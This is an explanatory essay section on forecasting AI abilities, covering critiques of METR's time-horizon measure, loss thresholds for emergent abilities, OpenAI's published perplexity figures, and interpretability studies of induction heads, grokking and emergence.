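Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of language models, rejects the measure itself. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praise METR's tasks but call its combination of human time and success rate arbitrary. For instance, the time people take to count the words in a passage depends almost entirely on its length. They think one could probably assemble a reasonable set of tasks on which GPT-4's horizon was 30 seconds, and another on which it was 20 minutes.

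Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, gives this objection partial support. He reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for models rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. For tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, the time made almost no difference to how difficult they were for the models. Outside that range, the relationship was close to the one METR assumes.

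A small improvement can carry a model across the flat range, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models crossed most of the flat range between GPT-4 and o1, so some of the apparent acceleration around 2024 may come from the tasks. The later rise from 40 minutes to several hours is more impressive than it looks on METR's chart.

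After METR published its estimate for Mythos, Marcus argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50 percent success rate does not measure reliability, that there were no data at 95 or 99 percent, and that the tasks cover only software. He also thinks much of the recent progress came from tools such as code interpreters, not from larger models. If so, the horizon is still good evidence of what a complete product can do but poor evidence of what scale contributes. His point about reliability is his strongest, although the 80 percent horizon has also grown, which partly answers it.

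The tasks are also unusually forgiving. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences from real work that METR acknowledges: a program scores every task, no task involves other agents, few require the model to use a limited resource sparingly, and very few penalise mistakes heavily. The last difference favours models that make mistakes and then fix them. A model with a long horizon on these tasks might do much worse where a single mistake cannot be undone.

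Data from inside the companies suggest that models can handle much longer tasks in tests than in ordinary work. Naam, a technology writer, calculates from company figures that models succeed 80 percent of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the models' favour. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the gap arises because task length is measured by how long a person takes, and a specialist may finish up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers METR uses as its reference. Even a tenfold difference would leave the benchmark estimates three or four times as long, and it could not explain why OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Researchers may have given the models harder work as the models improved, which would hide some of the progress.

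To test less tidy work, METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, in a November update titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Exponential growth continued for some abilities, but models were weaker where the work called for judgement, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Neither task has an automatic check like the ones that let a model find and fix its own mistakes when programming.

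## Whether new abilities can be foreseen from prediction error and smaller models

Before training a model, developers can forecast how well it will predict text. If they also knew what models can do at each level of prediction error (loss), they could foresee a new ability even if it arrived suddenly. Some researchers have looked for a fixed relation between loss and ability, and others for early signs of abilities in weaker models that do not yet show them. This research covers the growth of models but not of their public use.

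### Equal loss, equal scores

Size is a poor guide to ability, because a small model trained on a lot of text can outperform a large one trained on less. Meta's LLaMA with 13 billion parameters scored higher on the MMLU benchmark than GPT-3 with 175 billion, although it took less computation to train. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues give this example in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* and propose ranking models by pretraining loss instead of size.

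The researchers trained more than 30 models from scratch on one mixture of English and Chinese text, using the same set of tokens and network design, so that only the models' size and amount of training varied. The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each. They saved a copy of each of these models every 43 billion tokens and ran it on 12 tests, from trivia and reading comprehension to school mathematics. They also trained 28 smaller models on between 33 and 500 billion tokens.

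Scores plotted against loss fell on the same curve for models of all sizes. A large model early in training and a smaller one much later in training did equally well if their losses were equal. Meta's published figures for LLaMA models of 7 to 65 billion parameters mostly followed the same pattern, although the largest model lagged behind the others early in training.

On eight of the 12 tests, scores rose from the start and almost in a straight line as loss fell, with correlations between −0.96 and −0.99. For such tests, a developer could fit a line to small models' results, forecast a large model's loss and use the line to estimate its score.

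### Tests that models fail until the loss is low enough

The other four tests were MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exam questions called C-Eval, the GSM8K mathematics problems and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, all three main models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, after which their scores climbed gradually instead of jumping. Nothing in the earlier, flat scores indicated that they would rise.

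Du and colleagues accordingly redefined an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss. If a score of 0 stands for guessing, performance at loss L is

score(L) = 0 if L ≥ η, and f(L) if L < η

where η is the threshold and f rises as the loss falls. With a fixed amount of training data, the loss depends on the number of parameters N roughly as

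L = E + (N₀ / N)^α

where N₀ is a constant and E is again the part of the loss that no model can remove. A model therefore gets above chance once N exceeds

N₀ × (η − E)^(−1/α)

This would explain why Wei and colleagues found thresholds in model size. It also means that a small error in estimating the loss threshold becomes a large error in predicting the model size needed to reach it. Suppose E is 1.7 and α is 0.1. If the threshold turns out to be 2.15 instead of 2.2, the removable loss has to fall to 0.45 instead of 0.5, and the model has to be almost three times as large.

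The scoring objection only partly applies to these results, because the bend on MMLU and C-Eval also appears under continuous measures such as the Brier score. Du and colleagues also point out a weakness in the Brier score. On questions with four options, a model that is always certain of A averages 1.5 (summing the squared errors over all options), while a model that gives every option 25 percent scores 0.75, which is much better, even though neither model uses any information from the question. Some of the smooth improvement that Schaeffer and colleagues found in multiple-choice tests may therefore come from models learning to spread their guesses. This criticism does not apply to their arithmetic results, which do not depend on the Brier score.

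The evidence for a threshold is weaker in mathematics. Du and colleagues scored GSM8K only by exact match, which can stay near zero while a model gets more of the steps right. They were surprised that the thresholds on all four tests were about 2.2, but one test is a translation of another and the remaining two resemble each other, so the agreement is less surprising than it seems. They suggest that these four tests are harder than the other eight. The results on RACE, a reading test, support this explanation, because RACE also uses multiple-choice questions with solved examples, but its scores rose from the start.

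The loss figure of 2.2 can't be applied to other companies' models, because loss depends on how engineers split text into tokens and on what the text contains. Models with equal loss may have equal ability only if they were trained on similar material. Du and colleagues cite work by Shin and others in which, after a change of training text, low loss no longer went with learning from examples. Berti and colleagues warn that loss can fail entirely to predict performance on material unlike the training data.

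A threshold also becomes known only after some model has crossed it. Researchers using the same data can then work out when a model of another size will cross it. A team whose models all had losses above 2.2 would have seen four flat score curves and could not have told whether they would start to rise at 2.2, at 1.9 or never. Du and colleagues agree with Wei and colleagues that extrapolating scores cannot predict such abilities, and they do not claim that further thresholds exist.

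### OpenAI publishes its losses

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, applies similar reasoning to the company's own frontier models. Companies usually keep the prediction error of such models a trade secret. Pachocki calls a pretrained model a compressor, because a program that predicts a text well can also store it in less space. In his simplified account of AI development, pretraining creates a model's abilities, and prompting and later training bring them out.

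The figures come from one fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code that the company kept out of training, according to the Hindustan Times. The middle column of the table below converts each loss into the geometric mean probability that the model gave to the correct next token, calculated as e^(−loss). This assumes that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Log-perplexity | Probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
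|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: productive use of chain of thought |
| Below 0.80 | 45% or more | Later models: "transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | A model that began to resolve open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Further abilities, which he does not name |

The model behind the first ChatGPT and one that solves open problems differ only slightly in average prediction error on code. Most tokens in code are routine, so progress on the few hard ones barely changes the average.

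Pachocki stresses that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at these levels of loss. He is confident that more abilities will come as loss falls, but does not claim to know which. Wei and colleagues took much the same position in 2022, but about size and computation rather than loss. Zvi Mowshowitz, who discusses the essay on his Substack, thezvi, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI. Yudkowsky says more bluntly that nobody on Earth predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale.

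Mathematics is an especially informative case because OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year while tracking their loss. The solutions still came as a surprise when the company upgraded to the model with a loss of about 0.76. Pachocki does not give success rates for earlier models. The ability may have grown steadily as loss fell, or earlier models may have come close on many problems without solving any.

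### Three years in which the loss barely moved

Loss and ability are much less closely related than the table suggests. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little on OpenAI's loss chart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from later training and the move to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as an exception. METR's estimate of the time horizon rose from 4 minutes to 3 hours between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and there would have been almost no sign of this in the loss curve.

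The programmer Simon Willison also noticed a change near the end of the flat stretch. In January 2026 he described GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as an inflection point, where small improvements had carried the models across an invisible line and they could suddenly solve many harder coding problems. This is one person's impression, and it fits "newly useful" better than "sudden". But OpenAI's test text is code, so the measure should have been more likely to register progress in coding than any other kind.

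Pachocki acknowledges the same problem in his own caveats, noting that a chain of thought greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its loss. He might reply that GPT-4's pretraining had already supplied the ability to reason and that later training only brought it out. This is coherent, and the evidence on reinforcement learning gives it some support. But if it is right, loss is much less useful for forecasting, because three years can pass between a model reaching the loss that makes an ability possible and a model showing that ability.

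The flat stretch also misled people about pretraining. Late in 2024, according to Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, news outlets reported that all three leading companies had been disappointed by their latest large training runs. OpenAI's run produced Orion, which improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. The research firm SemiAnalysis disputed the account of Anthropic, reporting that Claude 3.5 Opus had turned out well and that Anthropic was using it to produce training data for a smaller model instead of selling it.

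In 2025, GPT-5 used less pretraining computation than GPT-4.5, according to an Epoch AI estimate in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Continuing the earlier rate of growth would have required about 10^27 FLOPs. Josh You of Epoch estimated that such a run would occupy at least 200,000 of the roughly 500,000 chips OpenAI had at the start of the year. Cheaper ways to improve a model had also appeared. Epoch's researchers expected OpenAI to return to larger runs with GPT-6.

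The loss began to fall again, starting with GPT-5.3 according to Mowshowitz's reading of the chart, and Pachocki describes a steep acceleration in 2026. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computation, and partly to help from AI systems. Outsiders could not have predicted when the next fall would come even from a perfect scaling law, because scaling laws don't predict how much computation or data a company will buy.

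### How far to trust the curve

Part of the flat stretch may be an artefact of a change in tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. GPT-4o's tokenizer has a larger vocabulary than GPT-4's, so it can cover the same text with fewer tokens, each harder to predict. Suppose a file takes 1,000 old tokens and a model's average loss on them is 0.91, for a total of 910. If the new tokenizer covers the file with 900 tokens, a model that predicts the file equally well will have an average loss of 1.01. It would appear 0.10 worse, which is more than the whole improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

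If the company did not correct for the change, the chart could be missing some real progress between 2023 and 2025. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, who proposed the half-life model of long tasks, suspects the curve's shape is a product of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it but doesn't rule it out. The steep fall in 2026 would need a different explanation if the newer tokenizer stayed in use throughout.

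Taylor and McCoy, in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, describe such differences between tokenizers as systematic and propose a measure that corrects for them. A simpler remedy is to divide by the length of the text, which is the same for every model:

bits per byte = (loss per token × number of tokens) / (number of bytes × ln 2)

In the example, both models have the same total loss on the same file, so they get the same score.

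Within days of the essay, Microsoft showed that two companies could compare their models directly. Mustafa Suleyman, its head of AI, announced that the pretrained model MAI-2 Base had a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's test, which Microsoft had permission to use. He said this was in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The numbers are comparable because Microsoft uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI, but he acknowledged that Microsoft's access to the test was a special case. Other companies would need a shared test, and preferably a measure such as bits per byte.

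Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. The small size matters less for ranking models on the same files than for drawing conclusions about other kinds of text. Pachocki chose code because his company relies most on those results, but he concedes that code is a poor proxy for the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* also reports. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *Paloma*, instead measured prediction separately on 546 kinds of English text and code, because they did not want to assume that results on one kind carry over to the rest. A curve for mathematical writing or security reports might have a different shape from OpenAI's curve for code.

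Pachocki adds that nobody knows how low the loss on this code can go. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38 percent of the avoidable loss if the floor were 0.60, but only 13 percent if it were 0.30. He expects small gains near the floor to correspond to larger leaps in intelligence, so a forecaster who doesn't know where the floor is can't tell how large a step is still to come.

Mowshowitz accepts that mathematical results improved when the loss reached 0.76. His most important objection is that this correlation may arise partly because everything about the models improves over time. The later training, the tools and the computation spent on each answer may all have changed along with the loss between OpenAI models. According to PYMNTS, researchers at Google DeepMind also object that a low score does not prove that a model is accurate.

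A better test would give base models with losses of 0.91 and 0.76 identical later training and compare the results. Du and colleagues came close by holding the data and design fixed, so their evidence for a causal link is stronger than OpenAI's, although it comes from far weaker models. MAI-2 Base allows another test. If loss is what matters, the model should do about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol after comparable later training, even though a different company built it.

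### Forecasting a score from smaller models

Pachocki's second caveat is that loss does not correspond directly to any task people care about. To predict how a future model will do on a particular test, developers can study how weaker models do on it. The GPT-4 technical report includes a prediction, based on smaller models, of GPT-4's performance on the programming test HumanEval. Hu and colleagues later used the same test for their own prediction. Programming suits this method because models rarely succeed by luck, so researchers can extrapolate from even a small model's low success rate. Schaeffer and colleagues found in 2024 that performance on multiple-choice tests is harder to forecast. The curves that Ruan and colleagues fitted work only if some existing models already beat chance.

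New abilities are hardest to foresee when every existing model is only guessing on a test. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) asked whether such models can be used to predict that the next generation will succeed. They found that finetuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of a particular task, makes an ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. A model that does no better than chance with a few examples in its prompt may beat chance after finetuning on a few thousand.

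To turn this into a forecast, they finetuned small models on different amounts of data, recorded how the point of emergence moved, and fitted a curve that predicts where it lies without finetuning. Suppose models first beat chance at 10^21 FLOPs after finetuning on 10,000 examples, and at 10^22 after finetuning on 1,000. If every tenfold cut in examples keeps raising the compute needed tenfold, a model finetuned on ten examples will need 10^24. Real thresholds may not move so regularly, and the forecast is only as accurate as the fitted curve.

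Snell and colleagues tried the method on four benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, and in some cases could accurately predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would succeed. At the rate training computation has been growing, that is about nine months' warning. Larger open-weight models had already succeeded on these benchmarks, so the researchers could check their predictions but were not forecasting anything unknown. Still, this is the best reply so far to the argument that a flat line contains no information, because small models with flat scores still differ in how readily they learn the task.

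An average score can also stay flat while scores on some questions rise and scores on others fall. Wu and Lo found that easy and hard questions show opposite trends as models grow. Berti and colleagues explain that such trends, one U-shaped and the other an inverted U, can overlap so that the overall score seems to stagnate. The table gives an invented example of a test with equal numbers of easy and hard questions, each with four options.

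| Model | Easy questions right | Hard questions right | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 27% | 23% | 25% |
| Medium | 34% | 16% | 25% |
| Large | 60% | 24% | 42% |

Splitting the questions by difficulty shows that the medium model is better than the small one at the easy questions. A reader who looked only at the last column would miss this improvement and conclude that an ability emerged suddenly after the medium model. A score below chance can also reflect learning. A model that gets only 16 percent of the hard questions right may have learned enough to prefer a tempting wrong answer, which is arguably closer to understanding the question than guessing is.

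Lourie and colleagues were more pessimistic about such forecasts in 2025, arguing that scaling trends are unreliable for predicting task performance, as opposed to loss. Their warning is useful because the successful forecasts each cover only a handful of benchmarks. A forecaster with a new test has to decide beforehand whether it will behave like HumanEval, MMLU or neither. A record of predictions published before the models existed, including those that failed, would be more useful than another good fit to known results.

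### Abilities nobody has tested for

All of these methods require a test, so someone must already have thought of the ability. An ability can therefore be unforeseen in two senses. A forecaster may know the task but be wrong about when models will manage it, as happened with open mathematics problems at OpenAI. Or nobody may have thought of the task, in which case curve-fitting cannot help.

GPT-3 is an example of the second kind of surprise, at least for most people outside the company. In *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, an online forum exchange, one participant finds the model unimpressive because ordinary progress would have reached the same point within a year or two. Another replies that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with its perplexity on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text for measuring prediction. Both could be right, because the loss may have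 been close to the trend even though few people who followed that trend had asked whether a model could learn a new task from examples in its prompt.

An ability is easier to foresee once someone has named it. A laboratory worried about a particular kind of cyberattack can write a test for it, sample small models thousands of times to catch rare successes, and finetune them to see how readily they learn it. This could give months of warning about that attack, but it would give no warning about abilities nobody has thought to test for. Pachocki makes the same point about the next range of losses, where developers may not yet be testing for the abilities that appear.

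Pachocki proposes setting limits on loss itself. Developers would agree not to go below a given loss until they had reached a concrete milestone in monitoring what their models do. PYMNTS notes that he has not set a first limit or a date. One advantage of such a limit is that nobody needs to name the dangerous ability first. But if companies had stopped at GPT-4's loss in 2023, they could still have built most of the reasoning models of the next three years, because those models gained so much from later training. Pachocki partly allows for this by proposing limits based on "perplexity and other measurements".

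He predicts transformative abilities in the range from 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't name any, so his prediction will be hard to judge, because almost any impressive result from a model in that range could count as a success. He is more specific about research on pretraining. Because solutions in mathematics arrived so suddenly, he thinks AI systems could conceivably produce a similar run of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. He bases that forecast on the analogy with mathematics, not on anything that can be predicted from OpenAI's loss curve.

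## Whether anything changes abruptly inside the model

Test scores and loss don't show how a model arrives at its answers. A score can jump while the model changes gradually, or stay level while the model switches to a completely different method. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to examine the network itself, in a field called mechanistic interpretability. Their experiments address the growth of models but not of public use, and most follow a single network during training rather than comparing networks of different sizes.

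### A circuit that continues repeated patterns

A transformer processes text in layers. In each layer, components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied a pair of heads in different layers that work together to continue a repeated pattern.

Suppose each word is one token, and a text that has mentioned "Mr Dursley" reaches the word "Mr" again. The head in the earlier layer has already marked each token with the token that came before it, so "Dursley" is marked as following "Mr". The head in the later layer, called an induction head, finds the token marked this way and makes "Dursley" more probable as the next word. In general, after a sequence A B … A, the two heads predict B. This works for any A and B, including random tokens, so the heads can't be relying on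 a memorised table of common word pairs.

Olsson and colleagues measured how much a model gains from earlier text by comparing its loss on the 500th token of a passage with its loss on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, loss was lower on the 500th token, but by less than 0.15 until the models had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion, the gap had grown to roughly 0.4, and it stayed there for the rest of training. A gap of 0.4 means the model typically gives the later token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the earlier one. Induction heads formed in the same window, which for the large models was perhaps the first 1 or 2 percent of training.

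The change was big enough to cause a bump in the training loss, a short stretch where the curve falls more steeply than just before, because repeated names and phrases are common in ordinary text. Learning arithmetic would have no visible effect on the curve, because sums are rare. The models got better at predicting some words and worse at others. On the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, they got much better at completing "the Dursleys", which occurs several times. They got worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

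The shared timing is only modest evidence that the heads caused the improvement, especially for the large models, where the researchers had only 15 snapshots of training. They therefore also tested the cause by altering the models. One-layer models cannot form the circuit, which needs two heads in sequence, and they never improved much. When the researchers changed the design so that a single head could do both jobs, one-layer models improved too, and deeper models improved earlier. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the effect. The researchers did not run this removal test on their largest models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, so the evidence for those models is mostly correlational.

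These experiments are good evidence that a language model can change abruptly during training, but much weaker evidence about what a larger model gains over a smaller one. The bump appeared at every model size above one layer, and the final gap was about the same in all of them. A comparison of the finished models would show no jump, because each had changed early in training. GPT-3's largest version learned more from examples than its smaller versions did, and induction heads alone do not explain that difference.

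Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that the link between induction heads and few-shot learning is also weaker than it had seemed. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact code for the task shown by the examples in a prompt. Adding this code to the model's computation can make the model perform the task without any examples. They disabled each kind of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and few-shot accuracy fell far more without the function-vector heads than without the induction heads.

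Induction heads and function-vector heads are easy to confuse, because a head that scores high on one measure often scores fairly high on the other. When Yin and Steinhardt left the top function-vector heads intact and disabled only the remaining induction heads, models with over a billion parameters did about as well as when randomly chosen heads were disabled. They attribute their disagreement with Olsson and colleagues mainly to the choice of measure, since the gap in loss between early and late tokens does not closely track few-shot accuracy.

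Many function-vector heads nevertheless started out as induction heads and changed during training, while none changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction, the simpler mechanism, makes the function-vector mechanism easier to learn. If so, an abrupt change inside the model may help it learn an ability that relies on a different mechanism by the time anyone tests for it.

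### How a network stops memorising

Grokking, in which a network succeeds on new examples only after a long delay, looks even more abrupt. Steinhardt had cited it as a case of emergence. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported discovering it in small networks of about 400,000 parameters, trained to fill in blanks in tables of arithmetic results.

Success looked less sudden when the network saw more of the table. In one task, the network had to combine rearrangements of five objects. When the training set covered 25 to 30 percent of the table, removing one percentage point raised the typical time to success by 40 to 50 percent. At that rate, a network that sees 25 percent of the table needs five to eight times as long as one that sees 30 percent. With much more data, accuracy on training examples and new ones rose more or less together. *Omnigrok* (2022) reports grokking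 on images, film reviews and molecules as well, but the effect was relatively weak and required a slightly unusual set-up.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one such network was doing when it added numbers that wrap around at 113, as hours do at 12, so that 110 + 5 gives 2. There are 12,769 possible sums, and the researchers trained the network on 30 percent of them. It soon memorized those, and after about 10,000 passes through the data its accuracy on the remaining sums rose to nearly 100 percent.

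By then the network was adding numbers by rotating around a circle. It placed each number *a* at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number. It then combined the positions of the two numbers using a school formula from trigonometry:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

Finally, it gave each candidate answer *c* the score

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

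This score reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer. But with *k* = 1, an answer off by one still scores 0.998. The network avoided such near-ties by using five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adding the scores. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer off by one scores about −2.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by deleting parts of the computation. The network did no better than chance without the five frequencies, but it did slightly better than before when the researchers removed the other 95 percent of frequencies instead.

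Once the researchers knew the method, they could track its development with two measures. The loss with only the five frequencies kept shows how well the rotation method works alone, and the loss with those frequencies removed shows how much the network relies on them. Both changed steadily before accuracy on new sums jumped. The network first memorised its examples, then built the rotation method alongside the memorised answers. In the last phase, weight decay, which keeps shrinking the parameters during training, removed the memorised answers. Accuracy jumped only in this phase, after the network had learned the general method.

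The jump in the test score therefore followed a gradual internal change. Accuracy on the training examples stayed at 100 percent while the network went from remembering the answers to calculating them, so training accuracy did not reflect the change.

The researchers could not have used the two measures to make a forecast, because they had to study the finished network to find out which five frequencies mattered. The role of weight decay may also be specific to this set-up. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without weight decay or a similar pressure towards simplicity, but Power and colleagues had seen it without weight decay in their most dramatic run, which took nearly a million steps.

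Networks can also reach the same accuracy in different ways, so a perfect score on a task does not reveal which mechanism a network uses. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that Zhong and others produced qualitatively different mechanisms for modular addition by changing the training settings, although the paper itself argues that one abstract algorithm underlies them.

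### Discrete skills under a smooth loss

Many sudden changes inside a model can also add up to a smooth curve. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed this in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They assume that a model's abilities consist of separate skills that it either has or lacks, and that it learns the most frequently used skills first. If the frequencies of use follow a power law, so does the loss. For example, if the *k*-th most common skill is used in proportion to 1/*k*², the avoidable loss left after *n* skills is roughly proportional to 1/*n*. Learning ten times as many skills then cuts the avoidable loss to about a tenth, with no visible jumps.

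Suppose a word problem requires a model to read numbers, multiply them and convert units. In every 10,000 tokens of training text, 100 require reading numbers, 10 require multiplying and 1 requires converting units. Learning a skill reduces the loss by the same amount on each token that requires it.

| Skills learned so far | Share of this loss that remains | Word problem solved? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | No |
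| Reading numbers | 9.9% | No |
| Reading numbers and multiplying | 0.9% | No |
| All three | 0% | Yes |

Learning the last skill lowers the loss by less than 1 percent but takes the model from never solving the problem to always solving it. Nobody would notice that drop on a loss curve that averages over thousands of other skills.

Real skills may improve gradually instead of appearing suddenly. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), Okawa and colleagues trained image generators on simple pictures of objects that varied in features such as shape, colour and size, then asked for combinations missing from the training pictures. The success rate on a combination depended on the product of the success rates on its parts. If a model gets shape and colour each right 95 percent of the time but size only 10 percent, it gets all three right 9 percent of the time. Raising the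 success rate for size to 90 percent lifts the total to 81 percent. The same multiplication makes long answers hard under exact match, but here the parts are different skills that improve at different speeds, and the slowest to improve limits the total.

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, ask how a model could handle combinations of skills it has never seen. With 1,000 basic skills, there are about 8 trillion possible sets of five, while GPT-3 trained on only 300 billion tokens, so its training text cannot have included an example of every set. Arora and Goyal use the scaling law and some statistical assumptions about how skills occur in text to derive that halving the avoidable loss lets a model handle pairs of skills about as well as it used to handle single ones. In a simple case, a model that fails on each skill 10 percent of the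 time gets about 19 percent of pairs wrong, and halving its failure rate to 5 percent lowers that to just under 10 percent.

This theory predicts steady progress on combinations without requiring a sudden jump. It doesn't specify what a skill is inside the network. Neither do the other two accounts when applied to chatbots, because nobody has a list of the skills in ordinary text or of how often each one occurs. Those two accounts show that loss can fall smoothly even when the model changes suddenly inside, but they don't show that such changes are common.

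### Luck in training and a sudden rise in real words

Two networks of the same size, trained on the same data, can also end up with different abilities. Zhao and colleagues reported such a split between successful and failing models in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. When models split this way, their average score describes almost none of them. If successful models score 95 percent and the others 5 percent, and the share of successful models rises from 20 to 70 percent, the average rises from 23 to 68 percent, though no model scores near either figure. The average jumps because each model is more likely to succeed, while the large difference in ability is between individual models.

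Very small differences in a network's starting parameters can change what it learns. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, the philosopher Vladimír Havlík (2025) cites a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing a single starting parameter by about one part in ten billion can matter as much as redrawing all of them. Many different starting points may lead to equally good models, though, so this doesn't mean that every ability depends on luck.

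Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for a sudden change in one tiny model with 3.6 million parameters as it learned to write Shakespeare-like text one character at a time. They recorded the average length of the words in its output, the variety of its vocabulary and how many of the words were real. At one point early in training, these measures shifted together as the output changed from fragments to coherent words, but the loss did not change unusually.

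Hong and Hong present this as a genuine reorganisation because their measures are continuous and don't depend on a pass mark. But a word counts as real only if all its letters fit together, so slow improvement in choosing letters can produce a fast rise in real words, just as slow improvement in choosing digits can produce a fast rise in exact-match scores. The measures that shifted all describe the model's output, so they cannot establish that anything inside it reorganised. The experiment does suggest that sudden-looking changes are not limited to huge models.

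### A stricter definition of emergence

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, think that the debate about jumps has misunderstood the word "emergence". In the study of complex systems, it means that a simpler description of a system becomes possible. For example, an engineer can predict the flow of water from quantities such as pressure and total mass, without following individual molecules. Emergence in this sense doesn't have to be abrupt or surprising.

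For a language model, they ask for evidence that the network has formed simplified internal variables from which its behaviour can be explained or predicted without tracking individual parameters. They list five signs, of which at least some should be present:

- Adding more components produces a new organisation that has a simpler description.
- The system passes rapidly into such an organisation, as in a phase transition.
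- The model compresses what it has learned and uses the compressed version.
- It finds a small set of building blocks with which it can encode many regularities.
- It can use what it learned on one task to solve different ones.

Behaviour alone therefore cannot establish emergence. Krakauer and colleagues point out that a program may do nothing useful until its last piece is in place and then suddenly work, which does not make its success emergent. The word problem in the table would fail their test because unit conversion was only the last skill needed. They are especially cautious about language models because these systems, unlike water molecules, absorb a great deal of structure from outside. A model that had taken in every regularity in its training text would need no simplified internal description, however impressive its answers.

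Others define emergence more loosely. In the survey *Emergence* (2025), the physicist McKenzie requires only that the whole have a property its parts lack, and notes that nobody has established that discontinuity is necessary or sufficient for this. Havlík argues that neural networks clearly qualify, because the ability to recognise a cat belongs to the whole network and nobody could deduce it from the behaviour of single neurons. This use of the word may be reasonable, but it makes almost every learned ability emergent, including those of small models, so it does little to help decide whether larger models gain new kinds of abilities.

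By the stricter definition, the best case among these experiments is the network that learned modular addition. It uses a trigonometric formula with five frequencies in place of a table of 12,769 sums. The formula and frequencies account for 95 percent of the variation in the network's output scores, and deleting them destroys the ability. The network found this method by itself, but it was trained on only one narrow task, and nobody showed that it could use the method for anything else.

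Induction heads in small models come fairly close, because one short rule describes what the circuit does and removing the circuit removes the effect. Function vectors are promising evidence in somewhat larger models, since one compact code can stand for a whole task. Krakauer and colleagues find one result from image networks persuasive, where the statistics of the learned features changed character at the same point as the error curve. They also name a language-model study as a candidate, where the loss dropped as a new internal representation of syntax formed.

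Krakauer and colleagues are less sure about OthelloGPT, a transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Researchers found what looked like a representation of the board inside it, which would be a good example of compression. But another study described the same representation as a large collection of rules of thumb, and Krakauer and colleagues consider the evidence that the network uses it to choose moves weak.

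The jumps reported in the 2022 emergence survey are changes in test scores, so they do not meet the definition, though new internal mechanisms may well explain some of them.

### How little this shows about frontier models

The largest language model in these experiments has 13 billion parameters, and the clearest results come from networks thousands of times smaller. Frontier models may have trillions of parameters, and they also go through lengthy further training that none of these experiments examined. The experiments therefore cannot show whether a frontier model changed abruptly inside when it began to solve harder problems, or whether its successor works differently.

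In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that the gap between what models can do and what researchers understand about how they do it may widen as models grow. By mid-2024, researchers could extract recognisable features from models with billions of parameters, but finding a feature is much easier than explaining a whole ability.

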